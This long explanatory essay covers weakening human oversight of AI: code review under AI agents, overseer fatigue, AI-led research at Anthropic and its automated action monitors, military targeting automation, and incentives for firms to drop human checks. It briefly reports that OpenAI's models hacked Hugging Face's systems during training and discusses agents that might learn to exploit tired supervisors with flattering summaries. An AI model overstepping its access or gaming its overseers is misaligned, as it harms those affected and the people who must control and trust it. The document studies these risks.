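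The revert rate is much weaker evidence about slower damage. Developers can only revert faults they notice, and a security hole or a tangled design may go unnoticed for years, especially if fewer people read the code. The rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, and their share fell only because all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. It is mildly reassuring that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

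The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the reviewers decide what to merge. If they become more lenient, they merge more bad changes and the rate stays high.

The missing reviews may seldom have caught anything, a less worrying explanation that fits the same figures. The company could test this by asking experienced engineers to re-read a random sample of old changes, some reviewed by a person and some only by an AI. Without such a test, He and colleagues can say that human checking covered less of the code, but not how much protection the company lost.

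*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. The rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already reviewed less than other contributors' before agents were in use.

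*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from developers who owned little of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The study found the opposite pattern in work done without AI, which is what a cautious project would want.

### Do agents wear down their supervisors?

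A company short of reviewers can hire more, but this helps only if the reviewers can still recognise a fault. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Their argument draws on other people's research, and the paper reports no new experiment.

The argument is that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a user can read them, and she has her own work to do, so she relies on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation or a passing test. One study cited in the paper found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. The user also loses the skill to spot mistakes because she does less of the underlying work herself, as happened to the plant operators Bainbridge described.

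Developers often train their systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, this training may favour agents that write confident, oversimplified summaries, which make the next user's review even less careful.

The evidence becomes thinner along the way:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People check less well as prompts accumulate | Refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test | Measured, in an artificial setting |
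| People accept wrong answers from machines | Experiments in many fields, including medicine | Measured |
| Using AI weakens skills | Studies of writing and other work, with conflicting results in colonoscopy | Partly measured |
| Supervising agents weakens the skill to supervise them | Developers' own reports, and comparison with older automation | Mostly inferred |
| Careless approvals train agents to seek them | Users prefer and trust flattering models | Inferred |

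The third step often stands in for the fourth. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were handing over part of the writing rather than checking an agent's work, and brain recordings do not test skill. The preference for flattering models supports the last step to some extent, because it shows that people's approval does not always match quality. But the paper gives no example of an agent that learned to exploit tired supervisors, and it calls the loop "potential".

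Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes many steps on the user's behalf. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for users' habits to catch up. The first point is persuasive, but the second is a prediction, and the radiologists who rejected fewer and fewer of the AI's blood-clot warnings may have been adapting quite well.

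Others think that clearer explanations and better records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. These would help, according to the paper, but an explanation can itself be wrong, and no display removes the fatigue of a long session. The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make agents reliably do what people want. The paper's reply is that nobody has shown such reliability, and that training on ratings from inattentive people would make it harder to achieve.

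The paper recommends automatic checks as a supplement to human review, but in Anthropic's test, its classifier was so much better than the human check that the human one added almost nothing. The result applies to single commands that are plainly dangerous, and doesn't show that a classifier could judge whether a whole program does what a customer needs.

Some of the remedies are up to the companies that build agents, which could ask users to write down their own view before seeing the agent's, require extra verification before serious actions, and group related actions into a single review. Employers could schedule breaks and regular work without AI, and keep anyone who gains from an approval out of the decision. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and drop output targets that penalize careful reading, like the one the "2×" company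 had set.

Most of these ideas come from other fields, and the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. Asking for the user's view first may not help. In the trial of clinicians with a customised GPT system, those who gave their own opinion first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first. Monitoring reviewers can turn into surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Breaks and practice without AI take up working hours, so a firm under competitive pressure has a reason to skip them.

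### What "leading" AI research means

AI companies also use agents to develop their next models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the term comes from a six-level scale by the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

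More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5. By definition, then, a person supervised all of the 26%. The figure doesn't measure how closely, and as the "2×" company showed, a nominal reviewer may approve work without a comment. The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from its own internal records.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed completed work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them to people. The staff who assign tasks presumably read much of the output too, but when something looks suspicious, machines nearly always decide whether to alert a person. People set the thresholds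 for those alerts in advance, much as trading managers set limits before the market opens.

OpenAI also described its progress towards automated research in a September post. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that, in the same post, the company said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face. People at OpenAI could still pause training, but here they did so only after the hack.

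Outsiders rarely check what AI companies say about automated research. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR said that a staff survey had too small a sample to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

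### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that worked with very little human help. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles what a model for tabular data can handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 in model credit and extra money for processors. The two papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

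They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty servers. Their scientific judgment was much worse. One agent tried a few possible warning signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

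The agents did not lack criticism. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. (Since both papers were poor, a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.)

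Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own methods. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Both companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

Where the agents failed, they needed someone to tell them that an approach was hopeless, which is different from checking their code. No group in the study got such advice from a person, so the study can't show how much would have been enough. In the campus hacking contest, a few hints let an agent solve two of the five puzzles it had failed, but those puzzles had known answers.

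### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to put these pieces together:

Oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Under one definition, people achieve oversight when they understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for example by catching errors. The capacity for oversight is separate and includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company may have this capacity but leave it unused because review costs money.

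Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more work to check, and their mistakes may be harder to notice. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find faults in it, and a company may employ fewer of them. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential. On the other hand, agents leave detailed records, automatic monitors can read those records continuously, and researchers who have handed over routine tasks could spend the time on review. Future agents might also make fewer errors than people.

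The oversight needed and the oversight provided have no common unit, so nobody can yet calculate the gap between them. At the "2×" company, the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Human oversight clearly fell behind, but whether total oversight did depends on how good the AI reviewers were.

Chan and colleagues therefore propose separate measures. They suggest that companies start by recording which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, how researchers divide their time, and what agents have permission to do. Counting incidents in which an AI system subverted its controls would take more work. They also want governments to develop confidential reporting, because some figures would reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic has already published one of the proposed measures, the division of its computing power. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power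 it used for AI research and development went to safety work.

A retrospective study of how well oversight worked would take companies more effort than any other measure, but it would also be the most informative, because reviewers can miss serious faults even when hours of review and counts of approvals stay high. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands was a small step in this direction, but it used hired testers on projects that didn't matter to them. Testing the company's own researchers, with subtle errors hidden in the work of agents they supervise every day, would show much better whether human supervision of the 26% is more than nominal.

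## Military targeting: human approval under time pressure

Human approval matters more in war than in most other fields because an army can't undo an attack the way a software team can usually undo a bad change. However, the delay that approval causes can also do more harm in war.

An attack begins when a radar, camera or other sensor detects an object. Analysts or software identify it, for instance as a tank or a civilian lorry. A commander decides whether it is a lawful target and worth attacking, chooses a weapon and authorises its use. The weapon travels to the target, and staff assess the damage. A person can choose the target, approve one that software proposes, or let the system act and stop it if something looks wrong. After launch, an operator can stop the weapon only if it still receives signals.

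An opponent may act too fast for anyone to judge each target. Jamming, or deliberate radio interference, may also cut the operator off from the weapon, even when she has enough time.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

Missile defence has faced the first of these pressures for decades. The Patriot air-defence system was among the first US weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight, according to a 2017 paper for the research institute CNAS by John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The crew had to approve a shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system could fire unless the crew stopped it.

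An automatic mode is useful because a crew may not have time to judge each incoming missile. In the 2003 Iraq war, some Iraqi missiles took only three or four minutes from launch to impact. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to respond and needs 15 to judge each missile. It can judge four, so if twelve arrive together, it has to approve firing at them as a group or let eight through.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and intercepted at least eight. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery by mistake.

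The two aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so the batteries shot at only about one in 20,000. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare mistake was likely to kill somebody.

Fear of chemical warheads made it harder to hold fire. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing minimises expected deaths if the chance that the object is a missile exceeds about 0.2%. Only about 0.02% of the objects in the sky were enemy missiles, but a radar reading that made a missile ten times more likely would be enough to reach that threshold.

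The board blamed several faults. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, an arrangement better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the crews' skill at keeping track of other aircraft. This is a form of deskilling, though the Army's choice of training caused it as much as the machine did.

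According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted Patriot's classification of it as an incoming missile and decided to fire. Ten days later, the crew that shot down the F/A-18 made its launchers ready without realising that the system, still in automatic mode, would fire at once. Requiring human approval might have saved the F/A-18, although the Patriot crew had approved the shot that hit the Tornado.

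The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and said this would require changes to software, displays and training. It did not question the value of automation against a heavy missile attack. A crew could use the automatic mode when most objects in the sky are likely to be missiles, and approve each shot when most are likely to be friendly aircraft.

### The simulated dogfight

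Air combat also rewards quick decisions. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight companies' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. Heron Systems' program won, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. If the two had been equally good, the program would have won all five fights only one time in 32.

But the conditions favoured the program. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft must estimate from imperfect sensors. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel his aircraft move. Both sides had only guns. The program often attacked head-on, which training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide, but a collision in the simulator would have hurt nobody.

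DARPA and the US Air Force later let AI programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Two safety pilots on board could take over, but did not need to during the dogfights. The tests showed that a program could manoeuvre close to another aircraft within safety rules, but not that it was better than a pilot, because the Air Force did not publish who won and neither side fired a weapon.

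In 2025 a program from the German company Helsing flew a Saab Gripen E in exercises at longer range and signaled the pilot when to fire. The pilot still decided whether to attack, while the program handled the flying, where a machine's reactions help most.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation of rushed approval concerns Israeli strikes in Gaza, where the people approving targets did not face the deadline of an incoming missile. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army relied heavily on its lists early in the war, although a check of a sample had found about 10% of the identifications wrong. They said the main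 check before approval was that the target was male. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

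The testimony of six insiders is substantial evidence, but they were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. The military's reply mostly describes what analysts were required to do, and some may have done much less. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected would help settle the matter, but the military does not seem to have published any.

If the officers' account is right, their approval was nominal, because they could refuse a target but had almost no way to tell whether they should. Checking that a target is male reveals when the machine has marked a woman by mistake, but not when it has marked the wrong man. The officer who gave the 20-second figure said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

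The hurry came from the military's own demand for more targets, not from the speed of the enemy. Abraham's sources described constant pressure from above to supply them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 50 targets finishes in 17 minutes, while one who spends ten minutes on each needs more than eight hours. Commanders could have provided that time by assigning more officers or attacking fewer targets. At the software company that wanted to double its output, the demand for volume also came from within the organisation.

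### Drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine, lost radio contact has been a stronger reason to automate drones than speed. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. The link often fails near the target because of jamming or because the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends. With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last part of the flight, even if the link fails.

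Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without autonomy and between one and two with it. The figures do not come from a controlled trial, so the true gain may be smaller, but even half the reported gain would give an army a strong reason to adopt the technology. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

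With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target but may lose the chance to reverse that decision. If a civilian approaches the target after the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack and may not see what is happening.

There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, but this is one side's account of its enemy's weapon. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" and defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. That definition includes an air-defence battery in automatic mode, so the statement does not show how often drones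 in Ukraine attack targets that nobody chose.

Armies can also respond to jamming without giving up human control. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands where radio would fail. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot can steer until impact.

### Fatal delay or unintended escalation

The argument for removing human approval is that a military that waits for it may lose before it can respond. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The principles anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which means people would watch the actions rather than approve them first. They also warn that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress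 in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing current systems, so the reply does not contradict what the principles anticipate for future ones.

The argument from speed is convincing for missile defence, where a late decision is useless, but much less so for attacks on buildings or on people at home, which can often wait.

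The argument for keeping human approval is that automated systems on opposing sides could escalate a mistake before people can intervene. Suppose one side's system mistakes a patrol aircraft for an attacker and fires. The other side's system treats the shot as the start of an attack and fires back within seconds. Both systems have worked as designed, but the two governments are exchanging fire before either knows why. Trading programs reacted to each other in a similar way in the Flash Crash. An exchange could pause trading for everyone, but no one can halt both sides' weapons in a war.

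Most of the evidence for this danger comes from simulations. In a wargame that Yuna Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game with an invented crisis shows how this could happen, but not how likely it is. Human soldiers also make deadly targeting mistakes, as the title of Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) suggests, although he argues for human judgment based on his experience with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan.

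A state can set different policies for different weapons. An interceptor that destroys a missile over a country's own territory gives the attacker little new reason to retaliate, whereas a strike across the border may start a war. This favours automating the interception and leaving the strike to a person. But the Patriot cases show that even an interceptor can kill a pilot if it misidentifies the target.

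### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updates a 2012 policy. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, so a drone that follows a target its pilot chose would normally be semi-autonomous.

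The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it by hand, and the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons and situations. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area where she has good reason to expect only enemy tanks might satisfy the rule without seeing any of the tanks the weapon attacks.

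Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, and Patriot's automatic mode was built for this kind of situation. The directive requires testing under realistic conditions. Letting the required judgment vary is reasonable, but the directive sets no minimum time or information for the person who exercises it. A weapon could be designed to allow judgment and still be used in a way that gives the officer in charge 20 seconds per target.

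The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and, as quoted in a press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft law that would require appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon would find a law harder to change than its own directive, but the word "appropriate" would remain just as vague.

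International rules are further off. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Russia and the United States have opposed a new binding treaty and argue that existing law is enough. Their opposition had already put the outcome of the talks in doubt in September, according to diplomats cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

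The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. A proposal by seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to start negotiating binding rules failed, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a protocol that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed negotiations, but the consensus rule prevents a large majority from overruling the few states most likely to build these weapons.

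In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is political, with no legal force and no inspections. It also sets no limit on how much a leader may rely on machines for the information behind the decision. A president with a few minutes to decide and only a computer's warning to go on might have only nominal control.

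In 1983, the Soviet Union's warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five. Like the better bail judges, he used knowledge that the system lacked. This is only one case, but a wrong decision to launch could kill so many people that even a small chance of catching a false alarm is worth some delay.

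### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI can try to set their own limits on its use. In early 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, over the military's use of Claude. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic asked for two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026).

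The company did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that they might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough and the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said that the department had declined Anthropic's offer to help improve reliability, and that, as far as the company knew, the exceptions had not yet hindered the military's use of its models.

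On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. The formal letter came on 4 March. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said that the label covered only the use of Claude in contracts with the department, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court. Its executives have said the label could cost the company billions of dollars, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

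The government argued that a private company should not constrain military action, and that Anthropic's restrictions might disable systems during an operation. This is a serious concern because a commander needs to know beforehand what her software will not do. But The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that Rita Lin, a judge in California, pointed out in March that the Pentagon could have resolved it by no longer using Claude.

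Courts have since ruled differently under two laws. In August Lin struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless" and found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person".

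In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Neither case will decide whether a weapon needs human approval. If Anthropic wins, it could refuse without this penalty to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still buy from a company that agrees to supply it.

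## Why competitors drop human checks, and which rules stop them

A firm that insists on human checks, like Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, can lose business to a less cautious rival. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when such a firm will drop its checks and how large a penalty would keep it from doing so.

### Two firms and a costly check

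Suppose two firms sell the same AI service, and each must decide whether to pay people to check the results. The table shows one firm's profit, and the same figures apply to its rival.

| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps checks | 10 | 5 |
| Firm drops checks | 13 | 7 |

If the rival keeps its checks, the firm earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If the rival drops its checks, the firm earns 7 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping them. The firm does better by dropping its checks either way. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their checks and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither firm is reckless or wrong about what the checks are worth.

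Suppose a regulator fines firms that drop their checks. The effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected penalty is above 3, a firm that drops its checks while its rival keeps them earns less than 10, and keeping them becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A regulator that catches one offender in ten therefore needs a fine above 30. If the expected penalty is below 2, both firms still drop their checks.

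When the expected penalty is between 2 and 3, each firm earns more by doing the opposite of its rival. At 2.5, a firm that drops its checks earns 10.5 instead of 10 if its rival keeps them, but 4.5 instead of 5 if its rival drops them too. The stable result is that one firm drops its checks and earns 10.5 while the other keeps them and earns 5, so each has a reason to drop first. If they choose at the same time, another stable result is that each keeps its checks half the time, and both drop them a quarter of the time. A penalty of this size prevents some of the damage but leaves the careful firm badly off.

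Customers can do the regulator's work if they notice errors and take their business to the careful firm:

| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps checks | 10 | 11 |
| Firm drops checks | 8 | 6 |

A firm that keeps the checks now earns 10 instead of 8 against a careful rival, and 11 instead of 6 against a careless one, so the dilemma disappears without any law. But this works only if customers can see the errors, know which firm made them and are able to leave. Patients, for example, seldom learn that a second reader would have caught a missed tumour.

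Profits also don't measure harm to people outside the firms. If a check catches almost nothing, as when Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, two firms might drop it, earn 12 each and harm nobody. But they might also earn 12 each because their mistakes harm outsiders instead of them, and their accounts would look the same.

### Do careless firms win?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition between AI systems to work like evolution. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and variants that spread at different rates. AI development has all three, because companies build many systems, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. In his hypothetical story, people at first check a system's output carefully. After months or years without needing to correct anything, companies remove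 the checks "in the name of efficiency", and those that keep them lose to competitors that have removed them.

A company could easily make the mistake of dropping human checks because they have found no errors. Suppose a reviewer who never misses an error finds none in 1,000 decisions. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a check costs $10 and an error costs $10,000, checking pays whenever the error rate exceeds 0.1%, so even this clean record would not justify stopping.

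Hendrycks argues from history that developers have already given up safety for performance. People could inspect the rules of IBM's Deep Blue, but nobody can tell from AlphaZero's network why it makes a move. This shows that developers will sacrifice transparency for a stronger system. It is weaker evidence that they will give up oversight, since people can still test and stop a system whose workings they don't understand.

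Hendrycks also considers a government that is certain to lose a war if it doesn't give its weapons autonomy, and has a 10% chance of losing control of them if it does. If autonomy would prevent defeat, accepting the risk is rational unless losing control would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war. Hendrycks thinks losing control could lead to human extinction, but leaders who regard defeat as the end of their nation may not consider that ten times worse.

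In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They expect companies with strict human oversight to suffer "a significant competitive disadvantage", partly because employers pay taxes and minimum wages for human workers and nothing comparable for software. They also predict that companies and workers will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, in which case deskilling can begin before the machines arrive.

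The greater danger, in their view, is political. Economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to weaken the rules that protect human involvement.

This political argument requires different payoffs from those in the first table. Under that table's payoffs, both firms should welcome an expected penalty above 3, because it raises their profits from 7 to 10 and neither ever has to pay it. Firms have a reason to lobby against such a rule if they all profit from dropping their checks and outsiders bear the harm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

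The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that when a person must approve every action a system takes, the approval usually becomes a formality or the system loses to a less safe competitor. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight. People can also audit a system before its release, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict what it can reach, and build in automatic stops. They expect such control to make up a growing share of human work, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

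Regulation as well as market pressure can stop companies from competing by neglecting safety. American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed this way, since workers and customers bore most of the cost. These races ended when regulation made the companies bear it. Driverless cars are a recent example. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

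Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and Cruise's fate was due in large part to a regulator. The example is also better evidence that safety can survive competition than that human decisions can, because Waymo's winning product is a car with nobody at the wheel, though staff can advise it remotely.

The disagreement is over whether a system without proper human control will make mistakes that cost its owner more than the control would. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is usually true, or that law can make it true. Hendrycks and Kulveit's group expect it to stop being true. The mistakes may hurt other people, or come to light long after the firm has taken its profit. The machine may also become so reliable that human control costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and firms would then remove people even if they had to pay for every mistake.

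Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will leave people so far behind in most fields. They accept that it has happened in chess, but predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Bots have since roughly matched professional forecasters on mixed sets of questions, which weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, also argues that outside control isn't enough unless developers can give the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so the two sides disagree more about business than about war.

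Experts seem to think the race is dangerous but that safeguards would reduce the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they gave competition to develop and deploy AI a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. With practical safeguards, their average estimate was above 5% but no higher than 10%. These figures are averages of personal beliefs, and "catastrophe" could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the term covers harms of very different severity.

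### Contests that keep machines out

The simplest rule is to ban the machine, as over-the-board chess does with engines. To enforce the ban, organisers keep phones out of the playing hall and arbiters can search players. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. The international chess federation, FIDE, later banned him for six years and took away his title.

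Chess websites can't search players at home, so they compare players' moves with those of engines. Kenneth Regan, who measured the quality of freestyle games, also developed tests to detect cheating. Even a test that wrongly flags only one honest player in 10,000 will flag about a hundred if a site tests a million honest players. A cheat who consults an engine only once or twice a game may also leave too little evidence to detect.

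AtCoder, a Japanese site that hosts programming contests, restricts generative AI in its regular rated contests, with exceptions such as translating the problem. Contestants submit code from their own computers, so the organisers see the program but not how the contestant wrote it. They can investigate suspicious submissions and punish offenders, but a short, correct program from a language model can look just like one from a good programmer, and a contestant can rewrite it before submitting.

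Supervised finals are easier to police. At AtCoder's World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2025, invited programmers had ten hours to work on an optimisation problem. An OpenAI system competed against them as a separate entry under its own name, so nobody had to pass off its work as a person's. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and the system came second.

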